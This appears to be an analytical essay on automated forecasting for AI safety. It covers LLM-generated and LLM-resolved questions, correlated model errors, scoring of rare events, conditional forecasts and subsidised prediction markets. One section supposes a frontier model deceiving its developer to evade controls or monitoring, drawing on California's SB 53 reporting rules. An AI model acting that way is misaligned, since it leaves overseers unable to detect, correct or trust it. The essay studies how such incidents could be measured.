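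Other experienced forecasters rated 149 of the questions before they resolved. All 149 had received top marks from the automatic checks. The forecasters accepted 112 (the paper prints 122, but its percentages fit only 112) and rejected about a quarter, 25 as trivial or uninteresting and 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

FutureSearch also had five models forecast the full set. If the questions were mostly noise, stronger models would have done no better than weaker ones.

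| Forecasting model | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 0.123 to 0.146 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 0.141 to 0.157 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 0.146 to 0.163 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 0.155 to 0.176 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 0.168 to 0.191 |

The newest model did best, and within each family the larger model beat the smaller one. About 29% of the events happened, so always forecasting 29% would have scored 0.207, worse than all five models. More research also seemed to help. Gemini 3 Pro's score improved from 0.141 to 0.132 when an agent split each of 500 questions into smaller ones and forecast those first, though the gain could be luck. The questions therefore measure forecasting skill, but these results don't show that anyone needs the answers.

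### What the seeds and checks leave out

Bosse and colleagues sorted the 1,499 questions into 12 topics, none of which is AI. The largest topic is regulatory and policy actions, with 337 questions, including ones on approval of an eye drug and an EU rule on recycled plastic in cars. A few of these may be about AI. The topics closest to a large-scale danger are international security, with 168 questions, and oversight of Iran's nuclear programme, with 61.

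The choice of seeds explains much of this. A system that starts from the past two weeks' news will mostly generate questions about matters journalists already follow. It has little to work with on a danger that hasn't made the news, where a safety forecast would be most useful. This part is easy to fix because any text can be a seed. FutureSearch could use AI laws, developers' safety reports or research papers as seeds, and the paper suggests AI development and biosecurity as subjects for later work.

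The instructions to the agents are a more serious obstacle, because they steer the agents away from questions about disasters with a 1% chance, however useful an accurate forecast would be. A reasonable forecast on each question should fall between 5% and 95%, and ideally between 30% and 70%. Two good forecasters should be able to disagree by 20 percentage points, and a person should be able to find the answer in about ten minutes. These rules are sensible for a contest, where lopsided questions do little to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

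The ambiguity check can miss questions that become ambiguous only as events unfold. On Polymarket, a proposed outcome stands unless somebody challenges it, and disputes can go to a vote among holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency token. One market, on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025, drew more than $200 million in trading. He then wore a dark jacket and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether they were a suit.

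Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four models the rules of 549 markets that ended in disputes and 549 that did not, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Platform staff had presumably already removed the worst wording, so the result is weak evidence about rough drafts. But it suggests that reading the rules in advance won't catch most of the remaining disputes.

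### Why three models resolve little better than one

FutureSearch resolved its questions with three copies of Gemini 3 Pro, and used Claude Opus 4.5 on the 131 questions where the copies disagreed. This catches a mistake made by one copy, but not a mistake that all three make.

Such shared mistakes are likely when the agents find no report of an event and take that as proof that it didn't happen. A lack of reports is good evidence that the United States didn't attack Greenland, because an attack would have been widely reported, but it is much weaker evidence about obscure events. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong because they found no news reports and didn't search the list itself. Gemini also tended not to acknowledge when a question had no answer. Opus had stepped in on all five questions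 that the system annulled.

Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, measured the gain from having several models vote. The test used 1,189 resolved questions from Kalshi and three models from different developers: DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model identified as GPT-5 Nano in the text but GPT-4o in the tables. For each question, all three models received the same packet of up to ten search results, then had to answer yes or no and state their confidence. In a second version of the test, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers before the vote.

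| Method | Correct resolutions |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

If the models made their mistakes independently, voting should have helped much more. With each model right 82% of the time, all three would be right with probability 0.82³ = 0.551 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.363, so the majority would be right about 91% of the time.

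The models tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. If their errors had been independent, all three models would have been wrong together on about seven questions, but Kota's figures imply that this happened on 114.

The models all received the same packet of search results, which probably caused some of their shared mistakes. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten search results mentioned it, and all three models answered no. Agents that ran their own searches might have shared fewer mistakes. Kota recommends adding a "cannot tell" option, which might also have helped.

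The models changed only 88 of 3,567 answers during the debate, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. That net loss of two answers cannot explain the drop of seven percentage points in accuracy, which Kota blames on confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The models must have been doing worse in that run before the debate began, for reasons the study doesn't explain.

Agreement between the models is still a useful signal. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed and were highly confident, they were right 97.9% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 58% of the time. A platform could accept the confident, unanimous answers, but people would have to check the other 53% of questions.

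The gap between Kota's error rate of 17% and FutureSearch's 5% also matters for safety questions. FutureSearch's agents could search freely and had to resolve only questions that another agent had already judged easy to resolve, while Kota's models had to resolve whatever Kalshi had listed. Kota's models were 93% accurate on sport but only 58% accurate on 50 questions about companies, and many AI safety questions are about what companies do. Newer models probably resolve both kinds better, but the 5% error rate still applies only to questions that have passed a strict filter.

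### Turning a worry into a question

Someone who worries that AI models will deceive their overseers in real use, not just in tests, might ask, "Will an AI model deceive its overseers by the end of 2027?" This question isn't usable until someone specifies which models count, what deception means and who decides the answer.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, supplies some definitions. It applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists several kinds of "critical safety incident", including one in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe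 as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

The office must also produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of due dates, gives January 1, 2027 for the first summary and January 1, 2028 for the second. The worry could therefore become this question:

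*Will the summary due on January 1, 2028 state that the Office of Emergency Services reviewed at least one incident in which a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer?* The question closes on June 30, 2028, in case the summary is late. It resolves to no if the summary doesn't mention such an incident, and is annulled if the public cannot read any summary by the closing date. The definitions are those in force on the day of writing.

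The last rule is needed because the law may change. The law requires another state department to recommend updates to some definitions every year, and *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

This version is much easier to resolve, but it leaves out much of the original worry. It doesn't cover deception of users or outside inspectors, or deception that doesn't raise the risk of catastrophe. Even serious, well-known events can fall outside a legal definition. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Most importantly, the question misses any successful deception, because a developer cannot report what it never noticed.

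The public cannot check the answer either. The developer has the records of what its model did, and the state has the developer's report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* says that developers submit these reports confidentially, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The yearly summary contains only anonymized, aggregated information, and the law doesn't require it to list incidents by type. New York and Illinois have also passed incident-reporting laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and might provide other sources, depending on what they publish.

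Suppose, for illustration, that such an incident has a 30% chance of happening in 2027. If it happens, there is a 50% chance that the developer notices it, then a 60% chance that the developer decides it meets the legal definition and reports it, and then a 50% chance that the summary describes it clearly enough. The chance that the question resolves to yes is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.5%. A forecaster who accepts these numbers should answer 4.5%, and a reader who takes that as the chance of deception will greatly underestimate it.

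A resolution of no is only weak evidence that nothing happened. An incident would go unmentioned 85% of the time, so the chance that one occurred falls from 30% to (0.3 × 0.85) / 0.955, or about 27%. The forecast could also rise because developers got better at catching deception, even if the models behaved exactly as before.

Annulling the question whenever the truth stays hidden would not solve this, because it's almost impossible to confirm that no incident happened, while confirming that one did is easy. Nearly every remaining question would resolve to yes, and the best strategy would be to forecast close to 100% every time. It is more honest to ask whether an incident will be disclosed and publish a separate estimate of how often incidents come to light, though nobody can score that estimate without knowing about the hidden ones.

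FutureSearch's system would probably have rejected the question anyway. A 4.5% chance is below its preferred range. Its agents also look for sources that are already available or published regularly, and California's first summary isn't due until January 2027.

### How a small error rate swamps a rare event

Even when the evidence is public, an error rate that seems acceptable on ordinary questions can make the scoring of unlikely ones unreliable. If 1,000 questions each have a 1% chance of resolving to yes, about ten of the events will happen. A resolver that gets 5% of the true yeses and 5% of the true noes wrong will, on average, miss half an event and record a false yes for 49.5 of the 990 events that did not happen. It will therefore record 59 yeses, 84% of them false.

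In general, if an event has probability *p* and the resolver's error rate is *e*, the recorded frequency is *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*. With *p* at 1% and *e* at 5%, that comes to 5.9%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 1% will seem to be underestimating the danger by a factor of six. The Brier scores reverse the ranking too:

| Forecast on every question | Score with correct resolutions | Score with 5% errors |
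|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | 0.0590 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0579 |
| 5.9% | 0.0123 | 0.0555 |

A forecast of 1% scores best when the questions are resolved correctly, but the resolution errors raise the best-scoring forecast to 5.9%. A developer who tuned an agent on these scores would teach it to overstate the probability of rare dangers roughly sixfold.

The 5% figure may be too high here, because only one of the four mistakes in FutureSearch's sample was a false yes, among roughly 70 questions whose true answer was no. At that rate, 990 events that did not happen would produce about 14 false alarms, still more than the ten real events. But one mistake is too few to estimate the rate well, and a resolver is less likely to be wrong about whether a famous disaster happened than to misread a regulatory filing.

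False alarms take fairly little work to remove. Rechecking only the 59 questions that the resolver marked yes would take about 13 hours at 13 minutes each, compared with 217 hours for all 1,000. If those checks were accurate, the record would contain 9.5 events on average instead of the true ten, close enough for the forecaster who says 1% to score better again. But rechecking only helps where someone can look up the right answer, and it would not uncover an incident that a developer missed or did not disclose.

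## Whether the accuracy carries over to safety questions

A question can be well written and easy to resolve but still hard to forecast. In Wilson's summer comparison, the bots finished only 0.26 points behind the Pros, but this was on contest questions, which organisers choose partly because they resolve quickly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that researchers now need to learn how this accuracy declines on other kinds of question. Many safety questions are about AI itself, a subject on which good forecasters have a poor record. Others are about what will happen if a law passes, or about events that are unlikely, years away or barely covered in the news.

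### AI progress

Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof that its AI agents had found.

Earlier forecasters had not expected faster progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers whose median date was about 2054. Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the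 end of 2027.

He found the same pattern on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems; LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming; and the evaluator METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete, in hours of skilled human work.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
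| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

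Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. Only the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The misses began before 2025. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on existential risk. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would do on tests of maths, general knowledge and reading, and that superforecasters were further off. Todd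 also ranks superforecasters below AI experts on recent progress. So even if a bot matches superforecasters on elections and share prices, their accuracy may be a rather low standard for questions about AI.

Not every forecast was too low, though. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in a survey about AI in 2025, the pooled forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care. Forecasters also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees they were right. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that measurable progress has run at 65% of the pace in their own scenario, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. In that scenario AI reaches superintelligence during 2027, so progress at 75% of its pace is still very fast.

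In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made predictions for the year. Her median guess was that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The record was then about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model had reached about 12 hours by early March, although the measurement was very noisy (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours). She already thought her forecast was much too low. Results outside software were more mixed. She had given AI an 80% chance of organising a child's birthday party by the end of the year, but in August she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* that she could not tell whether any had.

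According to Alexander, some experts don't agree that there is a problem with forecasts of AI, and there is a decent case for their view. Events that a good forecaster puts at 5% should still happen one time in 20. More importantly, the benchmark misses probably share a cause. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that began in 2024, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

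Suppose the faster trend had a 20% chance of continuing, and ten benchmark questions all depended on it. A perfect forecaster would give each question 20%, and the answer to all ten would be yes one time in five. Someone who treated the questions as independent would calculate the chance of that as 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, and conclude that the forecaster was very inaccurate.

The reply is more convincing for one bad year than for several. If forecasters gave each new acceleration a 20% chance, they should see three in a row less than 1% of the time. The actual record is better than that, since the 2025 survey did well on benchmarks, but I doubt that one piece of bad luck explains both the 2022 tournament and the 2026 results. Most of these forecasts also came from people, because bots have only recently become good enough to compare with them. A bot trained to expect small changes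 could easily repeat the error, while one that extended the recent trend on a log scale might avoid it.

### Questions that begin with "if"

Policymakers usually want conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious AI incident is if Congress passes a safety law and how likely it is otherwise. Prediction markets rarely offer such questions, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. An agent will answer them on request, and FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell this as a feature.

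It is unclear how good the answers are. The Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year before Alexander's article and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement. They thought current models were still behind the best superforecasters, and would not guess whether the models were better or worse than an average smart person. The institute is working on a benchmark that should give a better measure.

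Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a legislator. Suppose one year in five is alarming, with AI accidents already in the news, and the other four are calm. Congress passes a safety law in 60% of alarming years and 10% of calm ones. The law cuts the chance of a serious incident in the following year by a fifth.

| | With the law | Without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an incident after an alarming year | 40% | 50% |
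| Chance of an incident after a calm year | 8% | 10% |
| Share of such years that are alarming | 60% | 10% |
| Conditional forecast | 27% | 14% |
| Chance if Congress always or never passed the law | 14% | 18% |

Both conditional forecasts are correct, but they make the law look as if it doubles the danger, because Congress mostly passes it when trouble is already on the way. The last row gives the causal effect by applying the first two rows to the same mix of years, one alarming year for every four calm ones, whether or not the law passes.

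An agent could do the same by forecasting each kind of year separately, and the experts Alexander consulted suggest something close to this. Ten yes-or-no background facts give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but Alexander thinks using an AI might cost only slightly more. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he paid $8 for one FutureSearch forecast. At that price, 1,024 separate forecasts would cost about $8,200, though an agent could reuse much of its research. At least one company tries a version of the method, but no study has shown how well it works. The method fails if the agent leaves out a fact that affects both the law and the risk, and nobody can be sure that a list of ten is complete.

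Checking a causal forecast is harder still, because no one can rerun history with one decision changed. The institute's answer is Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can replay a game many times to see the range of outcomes, or load a saved game, change one decision and measure the effect. They can then compare a model's accuracy on ordinary, conditional and causal questions about the same game. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gaps in accuracy between the three should differ from those in the real world. They might differ because a game has fixed rules and a known list of relevant factors, while a forecaster of AI law has to work out which factors matter. Good results in Freeciv would show that a model understands the concepts, which the earlier tests put in doubt.

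Human forecasters have already given conditional forecasts of AI risk. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, both if AI progress until 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers, and the institute's later work adds the experts' unconditional estimates.

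| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The institute summarizes this as a fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than 12. These ratios don't measure only the effect of rapid progress, because a world with rapid progress might also have a fiercer race between companies or weaker laws, and some of the extra risk would come from those.

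Such numbers can at least be checked for consistency before the outcomes are known. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the unconditional forecast would be an average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of each scenario. The 2030 row would then imply a 24% chance of rapid progress, the 2050 row 25% and the 2100 row 38%, although the chance of rapid progress by 2030 should be the same in all three. Medians need not fit together exactly, and progress could also be moderate, so the mismatch is not a serious criticism of the experts. An agent could run this check on every conditional forecast it makes, but forecasts that pass could still all be wrong.

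### How many questions it takes to test a 1% forecast

Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. He was inclined to reject both answers because he thought such systems probably aren't good at this kind of question. The answers are only 1.2 percentage points apart, but one is more than twice the other, and if the event were a catastrophe, that difference could decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

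Suppose that an agent gives 1% to each event on a long list, and that such events really happen 2% of the time. A statistician who wants to detect the error counts how many of them occur. If she accepts a 5% risk of accusing an agent whose 1% was right, and wants an 80% chance of catching one whose 1% was wrong, the number of questions she needs is approximately

n = [(1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)) / (0.02 − 0.01)]² ≈ 790

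The two square roots measure how much luck affects the result at each rate. The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and match her 5% and 80%. The denominator is the gap she wants to detect. With 790 questions, a 1% rate would produce about eight events and a 2% rate about 16, a difference just large enough to distinguish from luck. The formula slightly underestimates the number of questions needed because events come in whole numbers, and an exact test needs about 900.

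| Agent's forecast | True rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70 |
| 5% | 10% | 150 |
| 1% | 2% | 790 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 8,000 |

In each row the agent understates the risk by half. The spring FutureEval season had 297 scored questions at all levels of probability, so a contest of that size with only 1% events would need nearly three seasons to expose the error. ForecastBench has many market questions near 0%, but they don't help much because agents can see the market prices. Calibration between 0% and 5% is almost untested for neglected dangers.

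The 790 questions must also be independent. Questions about the same catastrophe by 2030, 2040 and 2050, or about ten harms that would all follow from one event, do not count as separate tests. Software could write hundreds of questions about unrelated unlikely events, such as a dam failure in one country and a coup in another. An agent's answers would show whether it handles small probabilities sensibly in general, but the agent could be calibrated on dams and coups and still be wrong about AI.

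While a track record is building up, a forecaster who underestimates the risk of a rare catastrophe will usually score better than one who estimates it correctly. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which happens once in 50 years on average. Until it happens, someone who says 0% has a better record than someone who says 2%. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that the first decade passes without the catastrophe, so an organisation that chose between the two by their scores after ten years would probably choose the one who said 0%.

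The Forecasting Research Institute publishes AI forecasts of catastrophic AI risk in its Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median of four leading models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, as of September 10, 2026, the median chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. For 2050, individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and the human experts had said 2%. The institute argues that parity on ForecastBench gives some reason to take the models seriously, and it does, but parity can't help anyone choose between 1.5% and 7.5%.

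Agreement between models doesn't show that their forecasts are accurate, as a good track record would. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 10%, and nine tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question, nine tenths answered between 0% and 70%. The models had no web access, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls. The 10% figure is therefore better evidence of what is in the models' training data than of how large the risk is.

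Forecasts of smaller harms are more practical to test. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. They put a quarter of that chance before 2031, which gives such an event a roughly 15% chance of happening by then. Forecasts that give lesser incidents a 10% or 20% chance could be tested with dozens of questions instead of hundreds. An agent that failed this test would deserve little trust about extinction, though one that passed would still be extrapolating from smaller harms.

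Some important risks fall between these extremes. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The 1.5% forecast concerns a rare event and is conditional, so it can be scored only on years when the condition holds.

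### Subjects, news coverage and distance

Accuracy also varies by subject. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same 150 questions from forecasting sites, 25 on each of six subjects. The models answered first from memory, then with up to ten news extracts from before the question's creation date. The table shows the lowest and highest share of correct yes-or-no answers among the four models.

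| Subject | From memory | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84–88% | 76–84% |
| Politics | 64–72% | 64–72% |
| Technology | 64–72% | 48–68% |
| Entertainment | 52–68% | 40–56% |
| Sport | 48–60% | 56–64% |
| Finance | 40–56% | 52–68% |

News helped on finance questions and mostly hurt on technology questions, the subject closest to AI. But each subject had only 25 questions, so a fall of 16 percentage points is four questions, and a subject can look easy because most of its answers are no. The study's Brier scores are less reliable than its accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitics questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. A model that is right that often and at least 50% sure of each answer cannot score worse than 0.34. The models may have interpreted the request for a "confidence" in different ways.

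One of the mistakes shows how thin news coverage can mislead a model. The question was whether applications to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, would open in March. Answering from memory, one model correctly said yes, because they had opened in March before. When given news search results about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and far more press coverage, it answered no. A newer agent would probably notice the mix-up and search again. But the study had already removed markets with little trading, so this was one of the better-known questions in the original collection, and a search on a more obscure question might return only irrelevant articles.

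Another error, trusting headlines that predict a change, is likely to be common in forecasts of AI law. A model was asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. It answered no from memory, then switched to yes after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. Tariffs did not exceed 150% by the deadline. News about a neglected bill often consists of announcements by its supporters, and an agent that reads little else could make the same mistake.

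Questions about laws and governments may be harder to forecast than questions about AI's abilities, even for people who know the field. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay in which Daniel Kokotajlo predicted how AI would develop. Most of Kokotajlo's technical claims held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but most of his political, geopolitical and cultural claims did not. Nardo argues that this is because extending a trend line works well for computing power, while forecasters have no equivalent method for politics. This is a single essay by an unusually good forecaster, but the explanation is plausible, and political questions make up a large part of AI safety.

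A question's exact wording can affect how it resolves as much as the politics does. In the 2026 survey, the institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. Both models were already on the market, so the order did not count, and foreseeing it would not have helped a forecaster on this question.

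Forecasts also tend to get worse the further ahead they look, though the evidence is sparse. Sempere quotes Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, as writing in 2015 that experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead. A 2023 study of slow-moving political changes was more encouraging, with a Brier score of 0.07 for expert forecasts 25 years ahead. But if 7.5% of the changes happened, giving each one a 7.5% chance would have earned the same score. Sempere also worries that forecasters who learn on short-term questions will keep trusting the status quo on long-term ones, which could be a harmful habit with AI.

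### Three AI forecasters beside a panel of experts

Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, has already used forecasting agents on a serious risk. It regularly surveys experts and the public, and its July 2026 round took place amid fights over electoral districts and renewed claims of election fraud (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). It published the experts' forecasts alongside those of three AI systems, from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with each system's reasoning and the Metaculus crowd's probabilities.

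The design is useful to readers but is a poor way to compare the forecasters' accuracy. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) explains that the experts answered only six of the yes-or-no questions. Mantic's forecasts date from June 16, Preseen's from July 8 and 21, and FutureSearch's from July 7 to 27. The experts could answer until July 27, and the Metaculus figures are from August 11. An expert could therefore have had almost six weeks more news than Mantic's system, and the crowd eight weeks more. If the experts turn out to be closer, part of the reason may be that they had more recent news.

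Bright Line Watch also publishes a version of the experts' forecasts that is corrected for pessimism. Human experts on democracy may therefore need the opposite correction from forecasters of AI progress, who mostly expected too little progress. A single adjustment for all AI forecasts would not suit both subjects, and finding the right one for each requires a record of resolved questions.

That record is only beginning. Bright Line Watch leaves resolved and annulled questions on the page, so bad forecasts stay visible, but it gives no accuracy scores for the experts or the AI systems. Six shared events would be too few to judge accuracy anyway, since it takes about 70 to show that events forecast at 10% actually happen 20% of the time. For now, the written reasoning is more informative, because a political scientist can check it for court rulings or state laws that a system has overlooked.

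## What theory says about supplying liquidity with agents

Bright Line Watch published the forecasts of its three AI systems as numbers, without a market. Buterin's millions of tiny markets would need counterparties, because a trader who thinks a price is wrong can act on it only if somebody takes the other side of the bet, and on a neglected question nobody does. An automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell, removes the need for a human counterparty.

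The term "market maker" is used for two different kinds of program. A pricing formula raises the price when traders buy and lowers it when they sell, without needing a forecast of its own. A quoting agent makes a forecast, then offers to buy a little below it and sell a little above it. The formula needs a sponsor to cover its losses, while the quoting agent has to cover its own and so depends on the quality of its forecasts.

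### A price without a forecast

The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), devised by the economist Robin Hanson. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, gives its general form. On a yes-or-no question, each yes share pays $1 if the event happens and each no share pays $1 if it doesn't. If traders hold *y* yes shares and *n* no shares, the program calculates

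C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and charges each trader the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The sponsor chooses *b*, a sum in dollars, in advance. A larger *b* means that traders must buy more shares to move the price. The price of a yes share is the rate at which C rises as someone buys more of them:

price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The prices of yes and no always add up to $1, and both start at 50 cents. Suppose *b* is $10 and a trader believes the event has a 90% chance. She buys yes shares until the price reaches 90 cents, getting about 22 shares for $16.09. If the event happens, the shares pay $21.97 and she makes $5.88. Otherwise she loses the $16.09.

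The sponsor's loss is capped. If the event happens, the sponsor pays out *y* dollars, having collected C − b × ln 2, where b × ln 2 is the value of C before anyone traded. Because C is always more than *y*, the loss is always less than b × ln 2, or 0.693 × *b*. The loss comes close to that limit only if traders have pushed the price of yes almost to $1, and the sponsor makes a profit if the price ends below 50 cents. With *b* at $10, the sponsor can lose at most $6.93 on one question and about $6,930 on 1,000 questions.

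The number of traders doesn't affect this limit. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) explains that each trader in effect replaces the previous forecast with her own. She collects the payment due on her forecast and pays the previous trader what was due on his. The payments in the middle cancel out, so the sponsor pays only for the improvement from the opening price to the final one.

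The same formula works for questions with more than two answers. A question about which of ten periods something will happen in costs at most b × ln 10, or $23.03. Platforms usually split such questions into separate yes-or-no markets, which makes the prices less consistent with each other. Zang, Andrade and Nakajima (2026), in *Who Aggregates Information?*, reconstructed 16,036 events of this kind on Polymarket. Buying yes on every possible outcome is certain to pay exactly $1, but they found that the cost of doing so rose with the number of outcomes.

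Hanson also showed that one LMSR market can cover every combination of several questions. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations, and a market on all of them costs at most b × ln 1,024 = $69.31, the same as ten separate markets. Traders could bet on whether an AI accident will happen if a safety law passes, without changing the market's probability that the law will pass. But the calculations can become impractical as the number of questions grows, and all the traders would share the same $69.31 subsidy.

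Researchers have used the LMSR on questions that few people would bet on otherwise. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a market with one asset for each of 41 scientific studies. Every asset opened at 0.50, and each participant received $50 to trade with. The big platforms have moved away from such formulas. Polymarket began with one but switched to an order book, where traders post their own offers. According to Aldridge, an automated market maker is worth its cost while counterparties are scarce, but a busy market no longer needs one. Most safety questions would never attract that much trading.

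### What a small subsidy pays for

A low ceiling on the sponsor's loss is also a low ceiling on what traders can earn together. Suppose the price is *p* and a trader who believes the probability is *q* moves the price to *q*. She gains b × ln(q/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, and one of these is negative. Weighting the two by her own belief gives

expected profit = b × [q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

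The part in square brackets is the relative entropy between her belief and the price, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. She can't expect to do better than this, because if she moved the price past *q*, she would pay more for the extra shares than she thinks they are worth. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, concludes that *b* is the price the sponsor pays for information.

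The last column of the table shows how large *b* must be for the expected profit to cover the $8 Alexander paid for one FutureSearch forecast.

| Price | Trader's belief | Expected profit if *b* is $10 | *b* that would cover an $8 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $3.68 | $22 |
| 5% | 10% | $0.21 | $390 |
| 5% | 2% | $0.12 | $660 |
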